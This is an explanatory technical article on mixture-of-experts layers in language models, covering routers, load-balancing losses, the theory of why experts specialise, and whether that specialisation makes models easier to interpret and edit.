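# Expert specialisation in mixture-of-experts layers and its value for interpretability

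## What a mixture-of-experts layer computes and what specialisation means

A mixture-of-experts layer is a part of a neural network that contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any one input. A small component called the router selects which ones to run. In 1992 Hampshire and Waibel published a speech recogniser with six experts, trained on six Japanese speakers. Five of the speakers each ended up with their own expert, and the network handled the sixth, a man, with a blend of the experts for the other three men. Early versions like this one ran every expert on every input and weighted the results. In 2017 researchers at Google Brain published a layer that saved computation by running only the few highest-scoring experts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe mixture-of-experts as the dominant choice for scaling large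 language models.

No one assigns functions to the experts. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, note that sending inputs down different paths may encourage experts to learn different functions, but nothing guarantees a useful division. The layer still interests interpretability researchers because, if each expert had one recognisable function, they could start from a list of functions rather than from millions of unlabelled numbers.

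### The layer inside a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a vector for each token, its hidden state. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, that vector has 7,168 entries. Each block of the transformer changes the vector twice. An attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer then works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place:

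$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

Here $r^{(l)}$ is the vector that enters block $l$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because the final vector is a sum, they can separate its terms and estimate how much a single component contributed to predicting the next word.

In a dense layer, all the parameters of the feed-forward layer process every token. For an input $x$, a typical one computes

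$$h = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The entries of $h$ are the layer's neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer puts $N$ networks of this design in the place of the one, each with its own weights and its own neurons.

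### One token, four experts

The router is usually a single matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, write the standard layer out as follows. The router gives expert $i$ a score $s_i$, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the layer adds up the outputs of the $k$ most probable experts, the set $\mathcal{T}$:

$$s = W_r x, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = p_i$$

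$E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its gate weight. Selecting experts in this way is top-k routing.

In an invented example, a layer has four experts, $k = 2$ and hidden states of two numbers. One token has the hidden state $x = (2, 1)$.

| Expert | Its row in the router | Score | Probability | Its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.49 | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.18 | does not run |
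| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | 0.02 | does not run |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.30 | (0, 2) |

Experts 1 and 4 run. The layer's output is 0.49 × (1, −1) + 0.30 × (0, 2) = (0.49, 0.11), and the residual stream for this token goes from (2, 1) to (2.49, 1.11). The example omits the rescaling that real models apply to the vector before it reaches the router. A second token with $x = (-1, 2)$ would score −1, 2, 3 and 0.5, so experts 2 and 3 would run and the two tokens would share no expert.

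Each score is the dot product of the hidden state and one row of the router's matrix. An expert's row is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the expert tends to receive tokens whose hidden states point that way. Topic and grammar can affect routing only if the hidden state encodes them.

Many models rescale the gate weights of the selected experts to add up to one, which would make them 0.62 and 0.38 in the example. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 efficiently, describes a router that computes 896 scores, passes each one separately through a sigmoid (a function with values between 0 and 1), adds a correction specific to each expert, and takes the top 16. The gate weights come from the scores without the correction, so an expert can be selected largely because of its correction and still receive a small gate weight. A log of which experts ran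 does not record how much each contributed.

### Load balancing, shared experts and the active fraction

Routers that train without any constraint tend to collapse onto a few experts and leave the others undertrained, as Lasy and colleagues note. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training minimises along with the prediction error. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give it in this form for $N$ routed experts:

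$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LB}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i\,\bar P_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LB}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RZ}}$$

$\bar f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $\bar P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the error in predicting the next token, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RZ}}$ regularises the router's scores, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two added terms. With four experts used evenly and $k = 2$, every expert has $\bar f_i = 0.5$ and $\bar P_i = 0.25$, and the load-balancing loss is 2. If all tokens went to experts 1 and 2, with average probabilities of 0.45 for each of them and 0.05 for each of the other two, the loss would be 4 × (0.45 + 0.45) = 3.6.

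The formula does not take the content of tokens into account. A layer that sorted its tokens by subject would receive the same penalty as one that sorted them by a meaningless feature of the vectors, provided that both kept the load even. A low loss also does not prove that the load is even. Tao and colleagues report a failure in which the loss improved while the imbalance grew.

Some developers balance the load across experts mainly by other means. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that family of models, describes adjustable corrections like those in Kimi K3, along with a very weak balance loss (weight 0.0001). The first three mixture-of-experts layers have no learned router, and a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts. Because the designers chose how those layers sort inputs, a study that found that each expert there handles its own set of tokens would only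 have rediscovered the function.

Many models add a shared expert, which runs for every token regardless of the router's output. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a shared expert can hold the knowledge needed for every token, so that the routed experts do not each store a copy. It also notes that a shared expert is optional. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B runs 8 of 128 experts per token and has no shared expert.

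The active fraction is the share of available routed experts that run for each token. A smaller fraction means sparser routing. The figures below come from Tao and colleagues' survey of twenty models. Interpretability researchers have done much of their work on models like those in the upper rows, while the largest open models resemble those in the last two rows.

| Model (year) | Routed experts per layer | Run per token | Shared | Active fraction | Parameters, total / active |
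|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 25% | 47B / 13B |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (2024) | 64 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% | 6.9B / 1.3B |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 32 | 4 | 0 | 12.5% | 20.9B / 3.6B |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.56% | 1.6T / 49B |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 896 | 16 | 2 | 1.79% | 2.8T / 104B |

Each token uses a larger fraction of the parameters than of the routed experts, because attention, embeddings and shared experts run for every token. If $P_{\text{always}}$ is the number of parameters in those parts and $P_{\text{expert}}$ is the number in one routed expert (counted across all layers), the total is $P_{\text{always}} + N P_{\text{expert}}$ and the active count is $P_{\text{always}} + k P_{\text{expert}}$. The rounded published totals for DeepSeek-V4-Pro imply that $P_{\text{always}}$ is around 24 billion, so even a complete explanation of the routed experts would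 leave out about half of the 49 billion parameters that a token uses.

### Neurons, features and ablation

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, such as legal citations and the names of fish. Polysemantic neurons are a major reason networks are hard to interpret, because their activity does not show which of their concepts is present.

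The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has dimensions by letting them share directions or neurons. Two neurons can hold three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the others. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5, which the next layer can discard because they are negative. When two features are present together, each reads only 0.5. Superposition therefore causes more error the more often features occur together.

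A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a longer vector $z$, in which only a few entries are active, and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

In the variant that Lasy and colleagues use, $\sigma$ keeps the largest few entries and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. Ideally, each entry of $z$ corresponds to one feature that a person can name. Developers have to train such a network for every layer they want to read, and Herbst and colleagues give this extra training as a reason for trying to read the experts directly.

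Ablation means switching off a component to see what the model loses. There are two ways to ablate an expert, and they can give different results. One is to set the expert's output to zero, so the token gets less processing than usual. The other is to remove the expert from the router's options, so the expert with the next-highest score takes its place.

### Three meanings of "specialised"

"Specialisation" has at least three meanings in the literature. In routing specialisation, the tokens an expert receives differ from the layer's average. In functional specialisation, what an expert adds to the residual stream differs from what the other experts in its layer add. In the third sense, the model needs an expert for one kind of task, so ablating that expert damages that task and little else.

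Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's training text is French, but 90 per cent of the tokens routed to expert A are French. Suppose also that A's weights are almost the same as those of expert B, which receives mostly Spanish and Italian. A's inputs are distinctive, but its effect is not, because B would do almost the same thing to a French token. If the router could no longer choose A, the French tokens would go to B and the layer's output for them would barely change, so the model does not need A for French or for anything else. A researcher who had only the routing log would still call A the French expert, and one who set A's output to zero without rerouting its tokens might agree.

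The other properties can also occur alone. An expert could receive a representative sample of all text and still push every token towards the same few continuations. Herbst and colleagues describe something close to this in OLMoE-1B-7B. They grouped the model's vocabulary into 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert departs from its layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. One expert in the final layer scored 0.065 for the tokens it receives but 0.349 for the tokens it promotes, which are mostly closing brackets in LaTeX. However, the input score ignores context, and Herbst and colleagues report that this expert is active in passages dense with mathematical notation, so a measure that included context might well find its inputs distinctive.

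As for the third property, an expert with mixed inputs and an unremarkable effect could still be indispensable for arithmetic, because other experts can replace it on everything else. Routing logs are a poor guide to this dependence. Wang and colleagues took an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a given subject, and tested the model on exam questions in that subject. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, because much of what the model needed for the subject was in the excluded experts.

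### Three claims to test

The argument that these layers help interpretability depends on three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

*Experts divide the work.* Experts within a layer differ in their inputs or their effects by more than chance would produce. This is the weakest claim, and something like it must be true of any model that uses its parameters well. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that experts would become duplicates if the router did not send them different inputs.

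*The division matches concepts that people recognise.* The same paper denies that this follows, since nothing in ordinary training aligns distances between hidden states with human judgements of similarity. As Lasy and colleagues explain, text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert must take several. These may be related, as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures are, or arbitrary. The work is divided in both cases, but a short label would be accurate only if the categories are related. Whether experts match recognisable concepts is disputed. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts reports of experts with a preferred subject with analyses that trace routing mainly to the identity of the token, and concludes from its own measurements that experts serve several subjects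 at once.

*The division makes the layer easier to understand and change.* Accurate labels for the experts would not be enough to establish this claim. An editor might know exactly which expert handles chemical names and still fail to remove the model's knowledge of chemistry, because other experts hold it too. An engineer might also find by trial and error which experts to switch off, without learning what any of them represents. The claim is also a comparison with a dense layer, and the result may depend on which dense layer is used. Herbst and colleagues mostly pair models that use the same number of parameters per token, which gives the mixture-of-experts model several times as many parameters in total, so they also compare OLMoE-1B-7B with a dense model of about the same total size.

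## Theory of why experts divide the work

All the experts in a layer have the same design and start from random weights of the same kind, so any division of work has to come from training. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) showed that this division depends on the error function. When training scores only the combined answer, many experts contribute to every case, whereas scoring the experts' answers separately tends to leave each case to one expert.

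### Three error functions

Their networks ran every expert on every input. Let $d$ be the desired output, $o_i$ the output of expert $i$, and $p_i$ the share that the gating network, the forerunner of the router, gives to that expert. Earlier systems had scored the blend of the outputs:

$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big\| d - \sum_j p_j o_j \Big\|^2, \qquad \frac{\partial E_{\text{blend}}}{\partial o_i} = -2p_i\Big(d - \sum_j p_j o_j\Big)$$

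The term in brackets is the error left by all the experts combined, and it is the same for every expert. Each expert changes to cancel this error, and when one changes, the error left for the others changes too.

The first alternative treats the gate as choosing a single expert at random, with probabilities $p_i$, and scores the expected error:

$$E_{\text{separate}} = \sum_j p_j \| d - o_j \|^2, \qquad \frac{\partial E_{\text{separate}}}{\partial o_i} = -2p_i(d - o_i)$$

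Now each expert has to produce the whole answer, and the outputs of the others no longer appear in its gradient. This function worked, but Jacobs and colleagues got better results from a third:

$$E_{\text{mixture}} = -\log \sum_j p_j\, e^{-\frac12\|d-o_j\|^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial E_{\text{mixture}}}{\partial o_i} = -h_i\,(d-o_i), \qquad h_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-\frac12\|d-o_i\|^2}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-\frac12\|d-o_j\|^2}}$$

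Up to a constant, this is the negative log probability of the target if each expert's output is the centre of a bell curve. Differentiating the logarithm puts the whole sum in the denominator and leaves only expert $i$'s term in the numerator. The resulting weight $h_i$ is the expert's responsibility, the probability that this expert produced the target, given what the target was.

Suppose the target is 5, two experts output 4 and 1, and the gate gives each a share of one half. The table lists the negative gradient for each output, so a positive value means that training pushes the output up.

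| Error function | Pull on expert 1 (output 4) | Pull on expert 2 (output 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Separate | 1 | 4 |
| Mixture | 0.9994 | 0.0022 |

Under the blended error, both experts move by the same amount. If the gate stayed fixed, they would stop at 6.5 and 3.5, which average to 5 although neither is right. Under the separate error, the worse expert moves four times as fast, so the two would become duplicates unless the gate shifted first. The mixture error gives responsibilities of about 0.9994 and 0.0006, so the better expert does nearly all the learning on this case, while the other barely changes and can still improve on different cases.

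The gate also learns from the mixture error, whose gradient with respect to the gate's score for expert $i$ is $p_i - h_i$. Training therefore raises the score of any expert whose responsibility $h_i$ exceeds its current share $p_i$. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) describes the gate as favouring experts that do better than average on a case, and each expert as improving on the cases where its share is high. By the end of training, the gate nearly always gives one expert a share close to 1.

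Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures of experts on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers. The vowels form two pairs, and the two vowels in each pair overlap. Each expert could draw only a straight boundary. At first all the experts moved towards the same compromise, because each received errors from all four vowels. Then some began to receive more error from one pair, and their boundaries moved apart. In one run, one expert ended up separating the first pair, and two others together fitted the slightly curved boundary within the second. The mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data as single networks of similar size and were equally accurate on new speakers. In every run, with four experts or eight, all but two or three experts ended with effectively no share of the mixture.

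### How selection separates experts that share an error

Modern layers again blend the outputs of their selected experts into a combined output $y$, and the training loss measures only the whole model's prediction from $y$. The gradient at a selected expert's output is therefore $g_i\,\partial\mathcal L/\partial y$, which has the form that Jacobs and colleagues blamed for coupling the experts.

What separates modern experts is selection. An expert outside the top $k$ adds nothing to the output, so the prediction error for that token does not change its weights. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, work out the gradients for the rest. Let $r_i$ be the router's row for expert $i$ and $w_{i,n}$ the input weights of the expert's neuron $n$. For a token with hidden state $x$,

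$$\nabla_{w_{i,n}}\mathcal L = \delta_{i,n}\,x, \qquad \nabla_{r_i}\mathcal L = \gamma_i\,x \qquad \text{if expert } i \text{ is among the top } k,$$

where $\delta_{i,n}$ and $\gamma_i$ are single numbers. Training changes the router's row and the expert's input weights along the same direction, the hidden state itself. After many tokens, both are weighted sums of the hidden states that the router sent to this expert.

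In the four-expert layer from the previous section, expert 1 had the row (1, 0) and ran for the token at (2, 1). Suppose that a larger contribution from expert 1 would have reduced the error, and that training adds 0.1 times the hidden state to its row, making it (1.2, 0.1). The score for this token rises from 2.0 to 2.5, and the score for a similar token at (2, 0.5) rises by 0.45. The score for the other token, at (−1, 2), stays at −1 because its hidden state is at right angles to (2, 1). If an expert helps reduce the error early in training, the router therefore becomes more likely to send it similar tokens, and the expert then trains on them.

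In the version that Ahrac and colleagues analyse, the gate weights depend only on the selected experts' scores, so an unselected expert's row in the router receives no gradient from the prediction error. In layers that apply the softmax to all the scores, that row receives some gradient because the expert's score appears in the softmax's denominator. The unselected experts' own weights receive none in either design.

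The feedback can start only if the experts already differ. Suppose two experts with outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$ share a token in proportions $q$ and $1-q$. The layer's output changes with $q$ at the rate $f_1 - f_2$, so if the experts are identical, the router has no gradient. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studies what happens just after random initial weights or noisy gradients have made the experts differ slightly. It approximates training near the balanced state and looks for a direction in which a small change to the router grows and which also points towards the boundary between the two kinds of input. The calculation covers two linear experts and does not prove that full training reaches the right division.

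Selection explains why experts separate when the router sends them different tokens. Two experts that always run together are instead trained on the error of their blended output. Both receive the same error signal, scaled by their gate weights, and this signal does not favour splitting the work into two functions that make sense separately. The theory therefore predicts a clearer division between sets of experts than within a set. In a layer that runs 8 or 16 experts per token, several experts may jointly perform a single function.

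### Collapse onto a few experts

The same feedback can leave most experts idle, which wastes capacity in a language model. An expert that the router favours receives more tokens, improves faster and becomes a better choice for later tokens, even ones unlike those it started with. Idle experts did little harm in the 1991 vowel networks, since two or three experts were enough for the task. Nowlan and Hinton even counted them as an advantage, because dropping their surplus parameters helped the network generalise.

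Collapse is hard to reverse because a softmax responds weakly when a probability is close to zero. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse this for routers that weight all experts. With two experts, let $p$ be the probability of the neglected one and $\Delta$ the advantage that it now has, meaning how much faster the error would fall with weight on it than on the other. Continuous gradient descent on the scores gives

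$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta$$

One factor of $p(1-p)$ comes from how the probabilities affect the error, and the other from converting a change in the scores into a change in probability. With $\Delta = 1$, the neglected expert's probability takes about 7 units of time to rise to 0.5 from 0.1, 54 units from 0.01 and 506 from 0.001. With more experts, recovery can be much faster if the dominant experts perform badly, because the probability they lose goes to the others.

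Whether a collapse lasts also depends on whether the experts keep learning. If they are fixed, the router can converge on a subset of them and drive the probabilities of the others towards zero. Xu and colleagues prove that when the experts train too, every expert keeps some probability in the limit. The favoured experts learn to fit the target, which removes the error and therefore the pressure on the router to change. The proof assumes a single target and expert outputs that training can change freely. The guaranteed probability can also be tiny when the experts learn slowly, so an expert may keep a nonzero probability but never be among the top $k$.

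*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) finds another obstacle to recovery. In its two-expert model, using an expert makes the router more likely to select it again, but this effect fades over time. The load balance can show hysteresis, meaning it may settle differently under the same settings depending on its history. The width of the range of settings where this happens depends partly on how strong the effect is and how fast it fades. Both results are reasons to prevent collapse early.

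The load-balancing loss from the previous section works against the feedback. Since $\bar f_i$ is a count, it has no useful gradient, and the loss acts only through the probabilities. For one of $T$ tokens, the gradient with respect to the score of expert $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{LB}}}{\partial s_j} = \frac{N}{T}\,p_j\Big(\bar f_j - \sum_i \bar f_i\,p_i\Big)$$

This is positive for overused experts, so training lowers their scores, and negative for neglected ones, so training raises theirs. In the earlier example of a collapsed layer, all tokens went to experts 1 and 2, which had probabilities of 0.45 each, while the other two had 0.05 each. Leaving out the constant $N/T$, the gradient is 0.45 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.045 for expert 1 and 0.05 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.045 for expert 3. If the probability of expert 3 had already fallen to 0.001, the upward push would be about 45 times weaker,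 so the penalty, like the router's own training signal, is weak for experts with probabilities near zero.

The adjustable corrections in DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 avoid this. In the version Ahrac and colleagues use, each expert's correction rises or falls by a fixed step, depending only on whether the expert is below or above its target load. They trained two language models of about a billion parameters from the same starting weights, one with each method. The busiest expert in a layer ended with 53 per cent more tokens than average under the balancing loss and 8 per cent more under the corrections.

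### A proof for clustered data

These arguments explain why experts become different, but they do not guarantee that the differences match any real structure in the data. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* that the differences can match the data's structure in an artificial problem.

Each input in the problem is a set of patches and belongs to one of $K$ clusters. One patch contains the direction $c_k$, which marks the cluster. Another contains the cluster's label direction $v_k$, and the sign of $v_k$ in that patch gives the label, plus or minus. A third contains another cluster's label direction with a random sign, as a distraction. The remaining patches are noise. All the directions $c_k$ and $v_k$ are at right angles to one another.

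A single network that scores each patch separately and adds up the scores cannot solve this task, however many neurons it has. For clusters A and B, an input with the patches $+v_A$ and $-v_B$ has the label plus if its marker is $c_A$ and minus if its marker is $c_B$. The other patches are the same, so the network has to score $c_A$ higher than $c_B$. With the patches $-v_A$ and $+v_B$, the labels are reversed, so it has to score $c_B$ higher. It cannot do both, so it gets at least one of these four inputs wrong. The two signs conflict in half of the data, so the error rate is at least one in eight when the distracting patch is as strong as the real one.

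A mixture of such networks does solve it. The experts are small convolutional networks with a cubic activation, and a linear router picks one expert per input. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough training examples and somewhat more experts than clusters, gradient descent almost always reaches zero training error and nearly zero test error. The experts fall into $K$ groups, each accurate on its own cluster, and the router sends each input to an expert in the group for its cluster.

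The proof follows training through two stages. The router starts at zero and training adds random noise to its scores, so at first every expert receives a nearly uniform sample of the data. By chance, each expert's initial weights line up slightly better with one label direction than with the others. Under a cubic activation, the alignment $a$ grows roughly in proportion to $a^2$, so a small lead becomes large. If $da/dt = 3a^2$, an alignment that starts at 0.2 grows without bound by the time one that starts at 0.1 has doubled. At the end of this stage, each expert handles one cluster almost perfectly and makes substantial errors on the rest. The router changes little until the second stage, when it learns which marker $c_k$ goes with which group, because sending an input to the right group now reduces the error.

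The activation matters because in a linear expert, every alignment grows at a rate that does not depend on where it started. Chen and colleagues trained mixtures with linear experts and mixtures with nonlinear ones on data with four clusters, in a setting that matches the theorem. They measured how mixed each expert's inputs were using an entropy that is 0 when every expert receives one cluster and about 1.39 when the clusters are evenly mixed.

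| Model | Test accuracy | Mixing of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Single nonlinear network | 72.7% | – |
| Mixture of linear experts | 95.9% | 1.16 |
| Mixture of nonlinear experts | 99.99% | 0.008 |

The linear mixture could represent the perfect solution, but training did not find it. The mixture still reached 96 per cent accuracy with a division that was largely unrelated to the clusters, so good performance is weak evidence that the division among experts reflects the structure of a task.

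The theorem also leaves out several problems that arise in practice. Its setup rescales gradients so that every expert moves at the same speed however few inputs it receives, which removes the feedback behind collapse. Even so, in one run with eight experts and 100 per cent accuracy, four experts took one cluster each and the other four received no inputs. The theorem does not cover transformers, layers that run several experts per token, or data whose categories overlap or nest, as those of language do. When the same researchers trained image classifiers, a mixture had no advantage over a single network on the ordinary ten-category CIFAR-10 dataset (95.3 per cent accuracy against 95.5), but it did better on a version built to contain clusters unrelated to the label (92.6 against 88.2).

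Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) extend the result from classification to regression in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*. In their problem, each cluster has its own function, and all clusters share another function whose coefficients sum to zero across clusters. A single network trained on all the clusters at once receives conflicting gradients for the shared function, and they prove that it fails to detect the clusters. The mixture of experts succeeds, and learning happens in the same order as before. Some neurons in each expert first pick up a weak trace of one cluster, and the router then learns from the differences between experts. The directions no longer have to be exactly at right angles.

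The result from Kawata and colleagues relies on a more artificial training procedure. They train the experts first, then the router in a single step, then the experts again from new random weights, and finally fit the output weights separately. They also switch from top-1 routing to running every expert whose score is at least zero. Language model developers train all the parts at once, so neither theorem covers the case in which a half-trained router and half-trained experts disrupt each other's training.

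### What a linear router can determine

Both theorems assume inputs that contain clusters from the start, whereas the router in a language model reads hidden states, which training also shapes. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* starts from this fact and argues that specialisation is a property of the hidden states, not of the routing mechanism. If so, understanding experts would be at least as hard as understanding the hidden states, and splitting a layer into experts would do little for interpretability.

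Its first proposition concerns two tokens with hidden states $x_i$ and $x_j$. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the few directions in which the model's hidden states vary most. Then

$$\|W_r x_i - W_r x_j\| \;\le\; \|W_r\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(x_i-x_j)\| \;+\; \|W_r(I-\Pi)(x_i-x_j)\|$$

The proof separates the difference between the tokens' hidden states into a part inside the main directions and a part outside them, then applies the triangle inequality. If the term from the outside part is small, tokens that are close in the main directions must receive similar scores. The paper's measurements on five trained models agree with this.

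The bound holds for any matrix, trained or not, but it limits only scores, so a small change in the hidden state can still change which experts are selected when scores are nearly tied. In the four-expert example, a token at (1.1, 1.0) goes to experts 1 and 4, while its neighbour at (1.0, 1.1) goes to experts 2 and 4. Very different hidden states can also receive the same scores, as the paper later notes, although its abstract calls similarity of hidden states both necessary and sufficient to explain similarity of expert use. The router in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 rows and takes vectors of 7,168 entries, so changes along at least 6,784 independent directions do not affect its scores. The paper treats this as a further difficulty for interpretation, but it is also an advantage, because someone explaining only routing can ignore those directions.

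The second proposition concerns load balancing. Write each hidden state as $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and the $\xi_i$ average to zero. When the scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and the average probabilities over many tokens are approximately

$$\frac1N \mathbf 1 + \frac1N\big(W_r\mu - \overline{W_r\mu}\,\mathbf 1\big)$$

where $\overline{W_r\mu}$ is the mean of the entries of $W_r\mu$ and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The individual parts $\xi_i$ have cancelled. The load is even only if all the entries of $W_r\mu$ are equal, so that the shared part adds the same amount to every score and has no influence on the choice. With the router from the example and $\mu = (3, 0)$, the shared part alone would contribute scores of 3, 0, −3 and 1.5, and experts 1 and 4 would win nearly every token. A balanced router has to ignore that direction and choose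 by what distinguishes the tokens.

This is an approximation for small scores, and it assumes that the router trains only to balance its load. In real training the router also learns to reduce prediction error, and according to the paper the shared direction should then shrink rather than vanish. Adjustable corrections can also restore balance by offsetting the contribution of $\mu$ for each expert, without changing the router's matrix. The shared direction depends on which tokens the loss averages over, so the size and variety of the training batch affect it.

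The proposition also bears on a finding about load balancing. In the two models that Ahrac and colleagues trained, the average cosine similarity between router rows was about 0.6 with the balancing loss and between 0.13 and 0.32 with corrections. They conclude that the loss erodes specialisation. However, adding one fixed vector to every row makes the rows more alike but changes every score for a token equally, so the router selects the same experts and routing can still be sharp. The model trained with the balancing loss also had a penalty on the size of the scores, which pushes all the scores in the same direction and could account for a component shared by all the rows. For any one token, the gradients of the balancing loss add up to zero across the experts, so plain gradient descent on that loss alone could not produce this shared component.

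### Whether specialisation belongs to the representation

Some evidence supports the claim that the hidden states come first. Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with one with no trainable parameters. It keeps a running average of the hidden states each expert has received and sends each token to the experts whose averages are most similar to the token's hidden state, with corrections for load. The model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.6 per cent. Most of what a router learns therefore seems to be a summary of the hidden states its experts receive.

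Nowlan and Hinton's vowel networks provide similar evidence, because changing the gating network's input changed how the experts divided the work. The experts always received the same two sound frequencies. The mixture grouped vowels by tongue position when the gating network also received only those frequencies, but grouped speakers when it received the speaker's identity. In a typical run with speaker identity, one expert handled 84 per cent of the men and another handled 87 per cent of the children.

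The representation alone does not determine how the experts divide the tokens. Given the same hidden states, a router with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) sorts tokens by the first entry, while one with rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) sorts them by the second. The running averages in the parameter-free router also depend on which expert received which tokens earlier, as well as on the geometry of the hidden states. The first proposition applies only to routing specialisation. It would hold even if all the experts in a layer were identical, so it cannot explain why their effects differ.

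In a trained model the influence also runs from experts to hidden states. Each expert's output becomes part of the hidden states that later layers read, and its gradients help to shape the layers before it. Xu and colleagues give an exact way to split a change in a router's scores during one training step from $m$ to $m+1$:

$$\Delta s = (W_r^{m+1}-W_r^{m})\,x^{m} + W_r^{m+1}\,(x^{m+1}-x^{m})$$

The first term is the change in the router, and the second is the change in the representation. The split could show which change affected the scores more, but not which change caused the other.

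A cleaner test holds the representation fixed and changes the experts. Chen and colleagues did this when they compared mixtures of linear and nonlinear experts. Their router read the raw input, which training cannot alter, and both mixtures used the same data, form of router and training method. The router separated the four clusters almost perfectly with nonlinear experts but left them mixed with linear ones. In that setting, at least, the division depended on what the experts could learn as well as on the geometry of their inputs.

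## The argument that separate experts are easier to understand and edit

*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (Oldfield et al., 2024) argues that if a layer splits its work into subtasks people can understand, its output is a sum of modular parts, each with its own function. People could then trace biased or unsafe behaviour to particular experts and correct it with little effect on the rest of the network. The argument depends on the subtasks being understandable, because experts can differ from one another without being easy to understand or safe to change.

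### Five premises and what would refute them

1. *The layer's output is a sum of a few separate contributions.* The layer's formula guarantees the sum. The contributions would not be separate if removing two experts together had a very different effect from the two single removals added up.
2. *Each expert receives a restricted set of inputs.* This would be false if an expert's tokens looked like a random sample of all the tokens that reach the layer.
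3. *A short description therefore captures the expert's function.* This would be false if short descriptions failed to predict, on new text, when the expert runs and what it adds.
4. *An engineer can trace a fault to one expert or a few.* This would be false if the fault survived the removal of any small set of experts, or if each new example of the fault led to different ones.
5. *Changing that expert leaves other behaviour alone.* This would be false if the change damaged unrelated tasks as much as an equally effective change to a dense layer.

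The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an expert can be described briefly because it receives few tokens. An expert might receive only 2 per cent of all tokens, but those tokens could be of forty unrelated kinds. *Interpretable by Construction*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a language model built from very small experts, reports that its author has not yet worked out what an expert computes, as opposed to what it tends to respond to.

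A comment on the same post describes how a sum of simple parts can still be hard to interpret. Two units could carry three meanings if one alone means "dog", the other alone means "cat" and both together mean "bird". Labelling the units "dog" and "cat" would then be wrong whenever both were active. A layer that runs 8 of 64 experts has about 4.4 billion possible sets of active experts, so it could hold many such codes. The commenter proposes checking whether pairs of experts that often run together carry more meanings than their separate activity would predict. Counting how often they run together would not settle this, because experts for two topics that appear in many of the same texts would also often run together.

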